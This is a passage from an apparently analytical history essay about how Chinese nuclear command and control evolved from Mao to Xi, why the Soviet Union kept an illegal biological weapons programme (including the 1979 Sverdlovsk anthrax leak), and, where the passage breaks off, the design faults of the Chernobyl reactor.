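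No known record shows that these regulations were a response to Wang's threat, and any government with a handful of nuclear weapons might want a short chain of command. The regulations were also slow to take full effect. Cunningham blames the political turmoil for delaying the communications they required, and Chinese strategists generally date the missile force's ability to launch without help from other units to 1984. The regulations constrained subordinates but left the members of the Commission, above all Mao as its chairman, as free as before.

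China's warheads and missiles were originally held by different organisations. From 1964 to 1979, the warheads belonged to a unit called 22 Base, which answered to the defence research authorities, so the Second Artillery, which had the missiles, did not control the warheads in peacetime. According to Stokes, Zhou and Nie isolated 22 Base from the rest of the army to protect the programme from the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and they chose its people for political loyalty. In 1979, three years after Mao's death, the Commission moved the unit into the Second Artillery but kept warhead management separate from missile operations. 22 Base has the same rank as a missile base, which presumably makes it harder for a missile base commander to demand warheads from it.

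By 1969 the unit had begun moving the central store from Qinghai to Taibai County in Shaanxi. Senior leaders had ordered preparations for the move shortly after the shootings of February 1967, and Stokes suggests that they wanted to get the warheads away from the unrest. But he also mentions the danger of a Soviet attack, and a 1958 survey had already identified Taibai as a possible site. A deep tunnel far from both the Soviet border and the unrest at the factory would have suited leaders with either worry, so the choice of site is weak evidence of their motive.

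### Order Number One

Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in early 1969, and in August the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China. Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, was running the armed forces. In mid-October he issued an instruction, known as Order Number One, that put them on alert and dispersed China's leaders around the country. This is the only time China is known to have alerted its nuclear missile units.

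Stokes writes that Lin apparently acted without Mao's clearance, and that the move looked close to a coup and infuriated Mao. Cunningham is more cautious because there is very little reliable information about what Lin intended or what the nuclear units did. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai say the order explicitly covered the missile force. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, points out that the force was weak and its missiles could not reach a Soviet city. The risk of a nuclear launch was therefore probably small.

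The episode exposed a weakness in the 1967 regulations, which had put the missiles directly under the Commission. This kept regional generals from controlling them, but it also gave Lin, the Commission's senior vice-chairman, more direct access. Storing the warheads separately offered some protection even against a man in his position, because the missile units he alerted did not normally hold any. Nobody outside China knows whether 22 Base released any warheads that October. The struggle between Mao and Lin ended in September 1971, when Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia.

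Fear of the Soviet Union also made Chinese leaders less careful in some ways. After the border fighting, they rushed the warhead for a new missile, the DF-3, into production before its proof test, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026).

### From the mountain to the launcher

Cunningham describes three levels of alert for the land-based missiles. At the first, which is normal in peacetime, the warheads and missiles are kept in different places. At the second, units prepare to carry out launch orders, and staff move into reserve and rear command posts that are otherwise empty. At the third, the units are ready to fire.

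Leaders from both the Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, a small group at the top of the party, have to authorise a higher alert and any use of the weapons. They therefore decide twice, first to release the warheads and then to fire them. The Soviet preliminary command also split the decision, but it only connected a circuit, whereas China's first decision sends out trains and lorries.

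A transport regiment takes the warheads under armed escort to smaller stores at six missile bases. From there, the warheads go to individual brigades, where specialists probably inspect them and fit them to missiles. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on an American military study of the system, adds that warheads sometimes travel by air. The launch order normally passes down the chain of command, but an automated network lets the missile force's headquarters send it straight to a launch company. If all communications fail, officers may deliver orders in person.

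The depot is well protected. Stokes lists video and infrared monitoring, fingerprint checks, a computerised inventory of the warheads and a battalion that guards the perimeter. But warheads are easiest to steal or damage on the move, and China must move them before it can use them.

Much less is known about locks on the warheads themselves. Until the 1990s China relied mainly on physical separation. In that decade scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with use-control devices, the coded switches that the Soviet Union already had. The United States did not help. Cunningham thinks China has probably developed its own since, perhaps with Russian help.

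The request is slight evidence against the view that authoritarian governments always put secrecy first, because by making it the scientists let a possible enemy infer that their own devices were inadequate. However, they were asking only for a way to constrain subordinates, and it is unclear how high in the government the request was approved.

### Why control came before survival

Cunningham concludes that Chinese leaders have put strict control of the missile force ahead of its ability to survive an attack. The main evidence is that they kept warheads and missiles apart even after China had probably acquired use-control devices, which in her view made the separation redundant. She also finds no sign that they have authorised anyone below them to fire if an attack kills them.

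At the peacetime level of alert, most of China's warheads are in one mountain complex, so an attacker could try to block the tunnels, cut the railway or kill the leaders who would have to order the warheads' release. Any missiles that survived would have only the few warheads already at the six bases. Stokes accepts that centralised storage is vulnerable to a disarming first strike. He says China designed the system so that enough weapons would survive for retaliation, but this depends on the attacker not knowing exactly where the smaller stores are or how many warheads they hold.

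China could reduce the danger by dispersing its warheads early in a crisis. But an enemy that saw them leaving the mountain might conclude that China was about to attack. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) explains that the United States keeps its missiles ready to launch partly to avoid having to raise their alert level during a crisis.

Keeping weapons away from soldiers makes misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who know how to handle them. In 1991, analysts in China's Second Artillery complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads. Few engineers in the unit responsible for the stockpile's reliability had ever inspected a warhead.

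None of this proves that leaders feared a coup. Cunningham's argument assumes that China has use-control devices, which it probably does, but if they are missing or unreliable, separate storage was never redundant. Chinese leaders also had a strategic reason to accept the vulnerability it created. According to Zhang, they judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped expanding it. Mao had told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. If so, China could lose most of its warheads and still have enough to deter an attack. China had also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it did not need to be able to fire quickly.

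Two facts still point to a political motive. China chose not to spread its warheads among the missile bases, which would have made them harder to destroy in a single attack but would have given base commanders large stocks of their own. Cunningham also finds that Chinese leaders have kept strict control over non-nuclear strategic weapons, which the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion cannot explain. The most likely explanation is that leaders wanted both safety and political control, and that for a long time their modest view of what deterrence required let them have both without giving up much.

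### More warheads and less delay

The growth of China's arsenal is now straining that idea of deterrence. Zhang puts the arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today. The Pentagon estimated about 200 in 2020. Its 2025 report estimated 600 for 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red alert*. The arsenal has therefore roughly doubled by Zhang's count and tripled by the Pentagon's. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also estimates about 600 warheads, with more in production.

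Zhang sees the expansion as a response to the United States, which has weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground and defences that might stop any that survived. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls China's nuclear restraint a myth that hides the dangers of the buildup. Cheng thinks even Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons. If Zhang is right, Xi is seriously worried about a vulnerability that earlier leaders tolerated.

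Most of China's warheads are probably still in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34, or roughly one in eighteen, may have been on missiles in January 2026, up from the 24 that SIPRI estimated in 2024, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Three developments, however, make it harder to keep storing warheads apart from missiles.

The most visible sign that China may be changing this practice is its construction of about 320 missile silos in three desert fields since 2020. The silos are for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which can launch within minutes because they don't need to be fuelled first. That speed is of little use if the warhead is stored inside a mountain in another province.

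Keeping warheads apart from missiles is harder with submarines, because a boat on patrol cannot collect its warheads after a crisis begins. Leaders have to send it out armed or accept that it cannot retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimates that Chinese submarines now patrol continuously with nuclear weapons aboard, while Kristensen says only that they might. Public sources do not establish whether the navy or the missile force handles these warheads. An officer also cannot deliver an order by hand to a submerged boat. Cunningham, drawing on Wu Riqiang, suggests that this could lead China's leaders to consider authorizing crews in advance to fire, which the leaders have apparently never done for forces on land.

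The third development is early warning. In 2019 Cunningham thought China was probably a decade away from being able to launch on warning, because it had no satellites that could detect a missile attack. China has moved faster. Cheng reports that it is now believed to have large radars at sites including Korla in Xinjiang and three such satellites, though the government describes them as communications satellites. In November 2025 the American researchers David Logan and Phillip Saunders judged that China had met, or nearly met, the technical requirements for launch on warning. American military intelligence says China is connecting its newer silos to a launch-on-warning system, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike".

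Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting this posture, but it is uncertain how many silos the posture will cover and how much confirmation leaders will require before firing. Some Chinese strategists think it is imprudent because of the risk of false alarms. Others dispute whether it would be consistent with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Launch on warning would make a disarming strike much less attractive to an enemy. But it would end China's practice, shared with the Soviet Union, of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. In the 1970s and 1980s, China built a network to detect such explosions. Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes, thinks Chinese leaders would have only "a couple of minutes of deliberation" under launch on warning.

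### A commission with two members

The Commission had seven members after the 2022 party congress. Xi, its chairman, has since removed five of them and much of the leadership of the Rocket Force, the missile force known as the Second Artillery until 2016. In July 2023 he replaced both the force's commander and its political commissar with officers from the navy and air force. Li Shangfu, the defence minister and a member of the Commission, lost his post that October. In October 2025 the party expelled two more members, He Weidong and Miao Hua, along with the naval officer Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force.

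In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the Commission's senior general, and Liu Zhenli, head of its Joint Staff Department. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who had run the military's anti-corruption body, on the Commission. State media reported Zhang Youxia's formal removal from the Commission on 28 August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The party expelled both men in September. The Commission still had only two members at the end of October, when Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders in August, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

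The official charges were violations of discipline and law. Some of these men may well have been corrupt, and anyone who has to trust officers with nuclear weapons has good reason to remove corrupt ones. Cheng reads the Rocket Force purges as a sign that Xi doubts the force's readiness and wants more political control over it.

Nobody outside the leadership knows whether joint authorisation means that the two bodies would vote, that everyone must agree, or that Xi could simply inform the others. China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the Commission's work, so even a full Commission of seven might not have been able to overrule him. Only one other member now remains, and he has watched five colleagues fall. He probably could not refuse to sign and keep his job, so by Svolik's logic his signature hardly constrains Xi.

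Xi has largely controlled appointments to the Standing Committee too, so it may not be a much stronger check on him, even though it has more members and most of them have no military career to protect. Joint authorisation therefore probably still prevents a general from using nuclear weapons without Xi, but does much less to prevent Xi from using them without anyone's agreement. This is an inference from who holds which job, since no known crisis under Xi has tested the arrangement.

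Storing warheads apart from missiles may have constrained the ruler more than the signatures have. A leader who panics cannot immediately fire a missile whose warhead is still in Shaanxi. Many people must first open the depot, load the train and fit the warhead, which leaves time for the alarm to prove false or for a colleague to change the leader's mind. No evidence suggests that Mao or his successors intended this constraint. It is a side effect of a system they built to control other people, and it weakens as China fits more warheads to missiles in peacetime.

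Launch on warning would weaken it further. The Standing Committee might not be able to meet in the few minutes available, and Cheng thinks Xi's distrust of the armed forces would make him reluctant to authorize officers in advance to make the decision. The easiest solution would be for Xi to decide alone, as an American president can. He would then depend on officers whose predecessors he had purged to tell him whether a warning was real.

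There are already some signs that Xi has trouble getting reliable information. Cunningham cites Chinese media reports of missile units that postponed exercises until they had their best people or ideal weather, to score well in evaluations. Tong Zhao, whose work Cheng summarises, argues that the loyalists around Xi have reduced debate about nuclear policy. In 2024, for the first time in 44 years, China test-fired a missile into the Pacific instead of inland, and one American analyst suggested that the military may have wanted to prove its reliability to China's leaders.

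China could still build the warning system and keep the option of waiting for an explosion before firing. A larger force that is harder to destroy should make waiting less risky, provided the surviving missiles have enough warheads within reach.

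## Why did the Soviet Union build banned biological weapons?

The nuclear safeguards in both countries mostly limited officers, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed on 10 April 1972, limits governments. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy any biological weapons they have. The Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty when it took effect in March 1975, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

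The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. Britain proposed the treaty in the late 1960s, shortly before the United States gave up its own biological weapons in November 1969. The British draft would have banned research and let inspectors visit suspect sites. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says that Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions. The final treaty restricted what rulers could do, but nobody could enforce it. It also allowed defensive research, such as work on vaccines, which uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research.

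Biological weapons specialists Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the programme in 2012. They relied heavily on interviews, including about a dozen with former Soviet weapons scientists. Russia's archives on the subject are closed, and revealing anything about the old programme is a crime there, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some Central Committee papers became available in 2006, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so historians have firmer evidence about how the programme survived under Gorbachev than about why Brezhnev expanded it.

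### A chemist and a general

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was making little progress. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who doctored his data. Igor Domaradskij, a former weapons scientist, claimed that the military command had considered closing the programme.

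Two men rescued the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo on science, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western genetic engineering. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the programme, wanted to keep it. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new methods were vital to national defence. He is said to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas can't vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political backing.

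At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme. A secret edict that year ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which started work in 1974. It looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to the military's 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed until 1985. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, also helped keep the programme going.

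Biopreparat was one of the programme's four main branches, and the others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites, plus a military test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The whole programme involved 65,000 people, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for a major war, and within a year of an order to start, they could together have been making thousands of tons of germ agents.

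The programme's weapons included the germs that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox, tularemia, glanders and several livestock diseases. Its scientists also tried to engineer strains that would resist antibiotics or escape detection. One project, called Hunter, tried to combine a bacterium with a virus, so that treating the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. But in 1990 the stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

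### Where Alibek's account differs

*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, describes a more menacing arsenal. Alibek, a military doctor, was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until 1992, when he left for the United States. He writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. He also says that by the 1970s it could deliver germs by intercontinental missile, and that in 1988 he attended a meeting about arming ten-warhead SS-18 missiles with anthrax.

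Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The only weapons they could confirm were sprayers for medium bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft, neither of which could have reached the mainland United States apart from Alaska. The accounts of the SS-18 may conflict less than they seem to, because Alibek describes officers working out how long it would take to grow enough anthrax, which they could have done without ever building the warhead. He is probably a better witness on production than on missiles, since he was well placed to know what the factories could produce, but even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for high-level military decisions.

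### Accidents in the laboratory and outside it

Soviet weapons scientists had protective suits and vaccines against some of the germs they handled, but the public's main protection was its distance from the laboratories. In 1937 Abram Berlin, a scientist at an institute outside Moscow, caught plague without realising it and travelled into the city. He infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin then moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

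In 1971, the remoteness of the Aral Sea test range failed to protect people outside it. During an open-air test of smallpox weapons, the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist. The infection then spread to the ship's home port, Aralsk in Kazakhstan. Zilinskas counts 11 further cases and five deaths, and dates the accident to 1972. Other accounts date it to 1971 and give a lower toll.

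In 1988, Nikolai Ustinov accidentally pricked himself with a needle in a laboratory at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia. He was injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola for which there was no vaccine or effective treatment, and he died about two weeks later. No one outside the institute is known to have caught the disease. According to Alibek, Ustinov's colleagues recovered the virus from his body and developed it as a weapon. Zilinskas confirms that the programme made a weapon from Marburg virus, but does not say that the virus came from Ustinov's body.

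### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

The worst known accident happened at a military site, although many accounts wrongly attribute it to Biopreparat. Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, housed a Defence Ministry institute that mainly mass-produced germs for weapons. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from it into the air. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites people involved in the programme as saying that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

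The KGB confiscated the hospital records from the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, so American and Russian scientists who investigated in 1992 and 1993 had to reconstruct it from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where each victim had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April.

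Of the 66 victims whose locations were known, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip. Their course began on 2 April, which helped to fix the date of exposure. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but rarely again that month.

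Sceptics objected that far more people should have fallen ill close to the compound. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40. But the cloud widened as it travelled, covering more people, and the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four.

They used the same model to estimate how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in a pipe shop 2.8 kilometres downwind died. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and susceptibility varies as much as it did in experiments on monkeys, a 2 percent death rate implies that each worker inhaled about nine spores. The total released would then be about four billion spores, or only a few milligrams. Other assumptions raise the estimate about 150-fold, to nearly a gram.

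American intelligence analysts thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax. That much would point to weapons production, whereas a gram could have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. If Zilinskas is right about what Compound 19 was for, defensive research is an unlikely explanation whatever the amount.

Early émigré reports put the deaths at about a thousand. Soviet doctors reported 64 in 1988. Meselson and colleagues counted 66, after dropping three doubtful names from a government list of 68 and adding one unidentified man. They did not interview anyone in Compound 19, so they may have missed some deaths there, but a toll near a thousand is hard to reconcile with the other records.

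### The tainted-meat story

Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax epidemic on contaminated meat. In March 1980 the state news agency TASS attacked American suspicions in an article called "A Germ of Lying". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the Soviet explanation plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), he reported that he had changed his mind after Russian pathologists showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. His earlier support for the Soviet explanation makes his later conclusion more convincing. It also shows that the cover story could persuade a careful outsider who had to rely on data that Soviet officials had chosen to release.

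It is harder to say how many people died because of the concealment. Local doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 people had died, judging by the dates in Meselson and colleagues' table. Until 12 April patients went to various hospitals, depending on which ambulance or clinic had seen them first. After that the city sent most patients with suspected anthrax to one hospital, where doctors treated them with penicillin and other drugs.

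Those drugs were appropriate whether the spores had come from meat or from the air, so the lie probably harmed patients less than the officials' earlier silence. The most common incubation period was nine or ten days, so a prompt warning would have left time to give antibiotics to people downwind before they fell ill. But it is unclear how soon the commanders of Compound 19 knew what had escaped.

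The meat story also misdirected the health response. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens, and officials burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints. If the teams had known about the cloud, they could have treated everyone at the ceramics factory, where 18 of the known patients worked. In mid-April the city began offering vaccination in the district where most patients lived, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

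Some officials seem to have suspected more than they admitted, since fire crews washed trees and the outsides of buildings. The commission running the response included the deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, a general who had helped run the Soviet biological defence programme. He later co-wrote a Soviet analysis of the outbreak.

### Why the programme continued

Boris Yeltsin was the regional party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time. He later said that he went to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production plant. The military stopped making anthrax in the city, but production moved to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat built a plant that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

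As in 1937, the authorities responded to an accident by moving the danger away from a big city. The move was expensive and made the public safer, but the leadership did not have to admit anything or give up any weapons.

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985 and promised more openness after the Chernobyl accident, but he did not extend it to biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers prove that he knew about the illegal programme. From November 1986 the leadership discussed it under the heading "Special Problems" and considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. This would have given up little, since the factories could have replaced the stockpiles. Even so, the destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989.

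Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas says March). He was the first defector from the programme. In March 1990 the British and American governments jointly asked Gorbachev to end it. They raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and he repeatedly denied to President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the programme existed.

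Gorbachev was politically weak by 1990. Military officials habitually lied to him, several republics were demanding independence, and he had turned to hardliners for support. His defence minister would join the coup against him in August 1991. Closing the programme would have meant confronting the armed forces when he was already vulnerable, so concern for regime survival may well explain his denials in 1990 and 1991. It is a weaker explanation for his caution in the late 1980s, when he was stronger and was pushing through other arms control agreements that the Defence Ministry opposed.

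Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, including those about Sverdlovsk. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it, but they kept their posts. After more defections, Britain and the United States said the work was still going on. That September they pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to let them visit the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

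Those visits would have provided some of the inspection that the convention lacked. Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996, and Yeltsin lost interest despite appeals from President Bill Clinton. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. Foreigners did enter the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, because American and European aid for converting them to civilian work came with access. Yeltsin had won a competitive election in 1991, so authoritarian rule alone cannot explain why the military laboratories stayed closed.

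### Fear, ambition and secrecy

Soviet leaders may have expanded the programme because they thought the Americans were cheating. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that American deception may have led to the massive growth of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

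Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also noted that the deception never appears in the Central Committee papers. But those papers begin in 1986, so they provide little evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Lower-ranking people believed the United States had a biological weapons programme because the KGB told them so. All the former weapons scientists who spoke to Leitenberg and Zilinskas had been required to attend KGB briefings about it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the claim was false, and their agents never located an American site. Fear of American cheating probably helped the Soviet programme's supporters win arguments, but the best-informed people probably did not share it.

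The ambitions of scientists and officers fit the timing better. Ovchinnikov needed money for a neglected science, Smirnov had a failing programme to save, and the General Staff was eager to match any new Western technology. Brezhnev left military questions largely to the Defence Ministry because he disliked thinking about them. All of these men could have acted as they did without wanting a germ war.

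The purpose of the weapons is still uncertain. Many of the former scientists thought China was the target, and Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff may have wanted to infect the survivors of a nuclear war. A secret arsenal can't deter anyone, so it was an odd choice for leaders who worried mainly about foreign attack.

Secrecy kept the programme from people who might have objected. Because it was illegal, it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons, and very few officials had clearance. Biological weapons never come up in Hines's long interviews with retired Soviet planners, which cover nuclear strategy in detail. Under single-party rule, colleagues can in principle restrain a leader, but they can't oppose a programme they haven't heard of. Secrecy therefore helps explain why the decision stood for twenty years, but it is a poor explanation for the original decision, since the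 people who made it knew what they were approving.

### Is Russia complying now?

Since Vladimir Putin took over from Yeltsin, Russia has again denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme. In April 2021 the American government said explicitly for the first time that Russia itself had one, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The US State Department (2025) repeated that finding in its April compliance report. It judged that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and pointed to costly renovations at a military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. Russia has never declared its military biological sites in the yearly reports that convention members exchange.

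The published evidence is weaker than the verdict. New buildings and laboratories closed to outsiders are consistent with a weapons programme, but also with secret defensive research. The State Department may have better, classified evidence. In 2014 Leitenberg thought outsiders couldn't know whether the military laboratories still did offensive work. He has since become blunter, and *The Unravelling* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia "does not care about" the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a death in a Russian laboratory raised new questions about plague research. As with Sverdlovsk, an accident alone can't show whether the work was offensive.

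The US State Department also assesses that China ran an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after it joined the convention in 1984. China has never disclosed such a programme, and the department says it cannot tell whether China has eliminated it.

Russia makes accusations too. In May 2026 its ambassador to the UN in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026). The convention still has no inspectors who could check that claim or the American ones.

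## Why were the Chernobyl reactor's known faults left in place?

When Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station, north of Kyiv in Soviet Ukraine, blew up on 26 April 1986, Soviet engineers had known for more than two years that its emergency shutdown system could briefly raise its power, and had measured the effect at Unit 4 itself. The station broke no treaty, so Soviet leaders did not have the reason for secrecy that they had with their biological weapons, and nobody in the government wanted a reactor that could explode.

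The fullest record of who knew what is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It is usually called INSAG-7, after the advisory group of nuclear safety experts who wrote it, and it includes two Soviet investigations. One was by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg that worked for the Soviet safety regulator. The other was by a group that included the heads of the two institutes behind the reactor's design. Both groups had an interest in who was blamed, so the points they agree on are more credible.

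### How the reactor worked

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms with neutrons. Each split releases a few more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, so power is steady when *k* equals 1 and rises when *k* is greater. Engineers define reactivity as (*k* − 1)/*k*, so power rises when reactivity is positive.

Neutrons leave a split atom too fast to split the next one efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons. In the Chernobyl reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, the moderator was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. About 1,660 metal tubes containing uranium fuel ran through the graphite. Water flowed through the tubes to cool the fuel, and the resulting steam drove turbines.

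Water also absorbs some neutrons. In most Western reactors it is the moderator as well, so if it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction fades. In an RBMK, the graphite kept slowing the neutrons even without water, so boiling mainly removed an absorber. More steam produced more power, which produced more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this feedback a positive void coefficient.

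The feedback depended on the state of the core. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a new RBMK core had a negative coefficient, partly because it contained about 240 extra absorbers. Operators removed these as the fuel burned up, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left.

Reactors are controllable because a small share of neutrons, well under 1 percent, are released seconds after the rest. If reactivity exceeds that share, known as β, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The designers' safety analysis assumed that losing all the cooling water would add at most 2β of reactivity, after which the reactor would shut itself down. According to calculations in 1980 and 1985, it would add 5β and the reactor would not shut itself down.

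### The control rods

Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons. Most entered the core from above and had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod, this graphite took up space that water would otherwise have filled. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so moving the rod changed the reactor's power more than it would have without the graphite.

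Popular accounts call these "graphite tips", though each was about 4.5 metres long. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before much of the absorber had entered the top. The reaction in the lower core could then speed up for several seconds. A full drop took 18 seconds because the rods had to push through water in narrow channels.

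The effect was dangerous only if most of the rods were fully raised. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorption still available in the core as a number of fully inserted rods. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly when the margin was about 30 rods, but raised it for the first eight seconds when the margin was 7.

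The rules called for a margin of 26 to 30 control rods at full power and an immediate shutdown if it fell to 15. They did not link the margin to how well emergency shutdown worked, and operators thought its purpose was to keep power evenly spread through the core. The control desk did not display the margin, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

### The night of the accident

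Unit 4 exploded during a test of a safety system. If the station lost outside electricity, its cooling pumps were supposed to run briefly on power from a turbine that was still spinning. The crew wanted to know how long that power would last, because it had run down too quickly in a test the year before. Shteynberg's commission thought the station should have found this out before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983.

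| Time | Heat output (MW) | Margin in rods (minimum 15) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 | 31 | Crew starts reducing power |
| 07:10 | 1,500 | 13.2 | Margin is below the limit |
| 14:00 | About half power | – | Crew disconnects emergency cooling; Kyiv grid controller asks for a delay |
| 23:10 | About half power | 26 | Power reduction resumes |
| 26 April, 00:28 | 500, then 30 | – | Power collapses during a change of control system |
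| 01:03 | 200 | – | Crew has steadied the power |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | About 8 | Computer records data for the margin but doesn't calculate it |
| 01:23:04 | 200 | – | Test begins |
| 01:23:40 | About 200 | – | Engineer presses the emergency button |
| 01:23:43 | Over 530 | – | Alarms show power rising too fast |
| 01:23:49 | – | – | Signal indicates a burst fuel channel |

The power collapse at 00:28 left the crew with a reactor that was hard to restart. Fission produces xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons. At high power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms, but it accumulates when power drops. The crew pulled out more rods to overcome it, but reached only 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test even though the plan called for 700.

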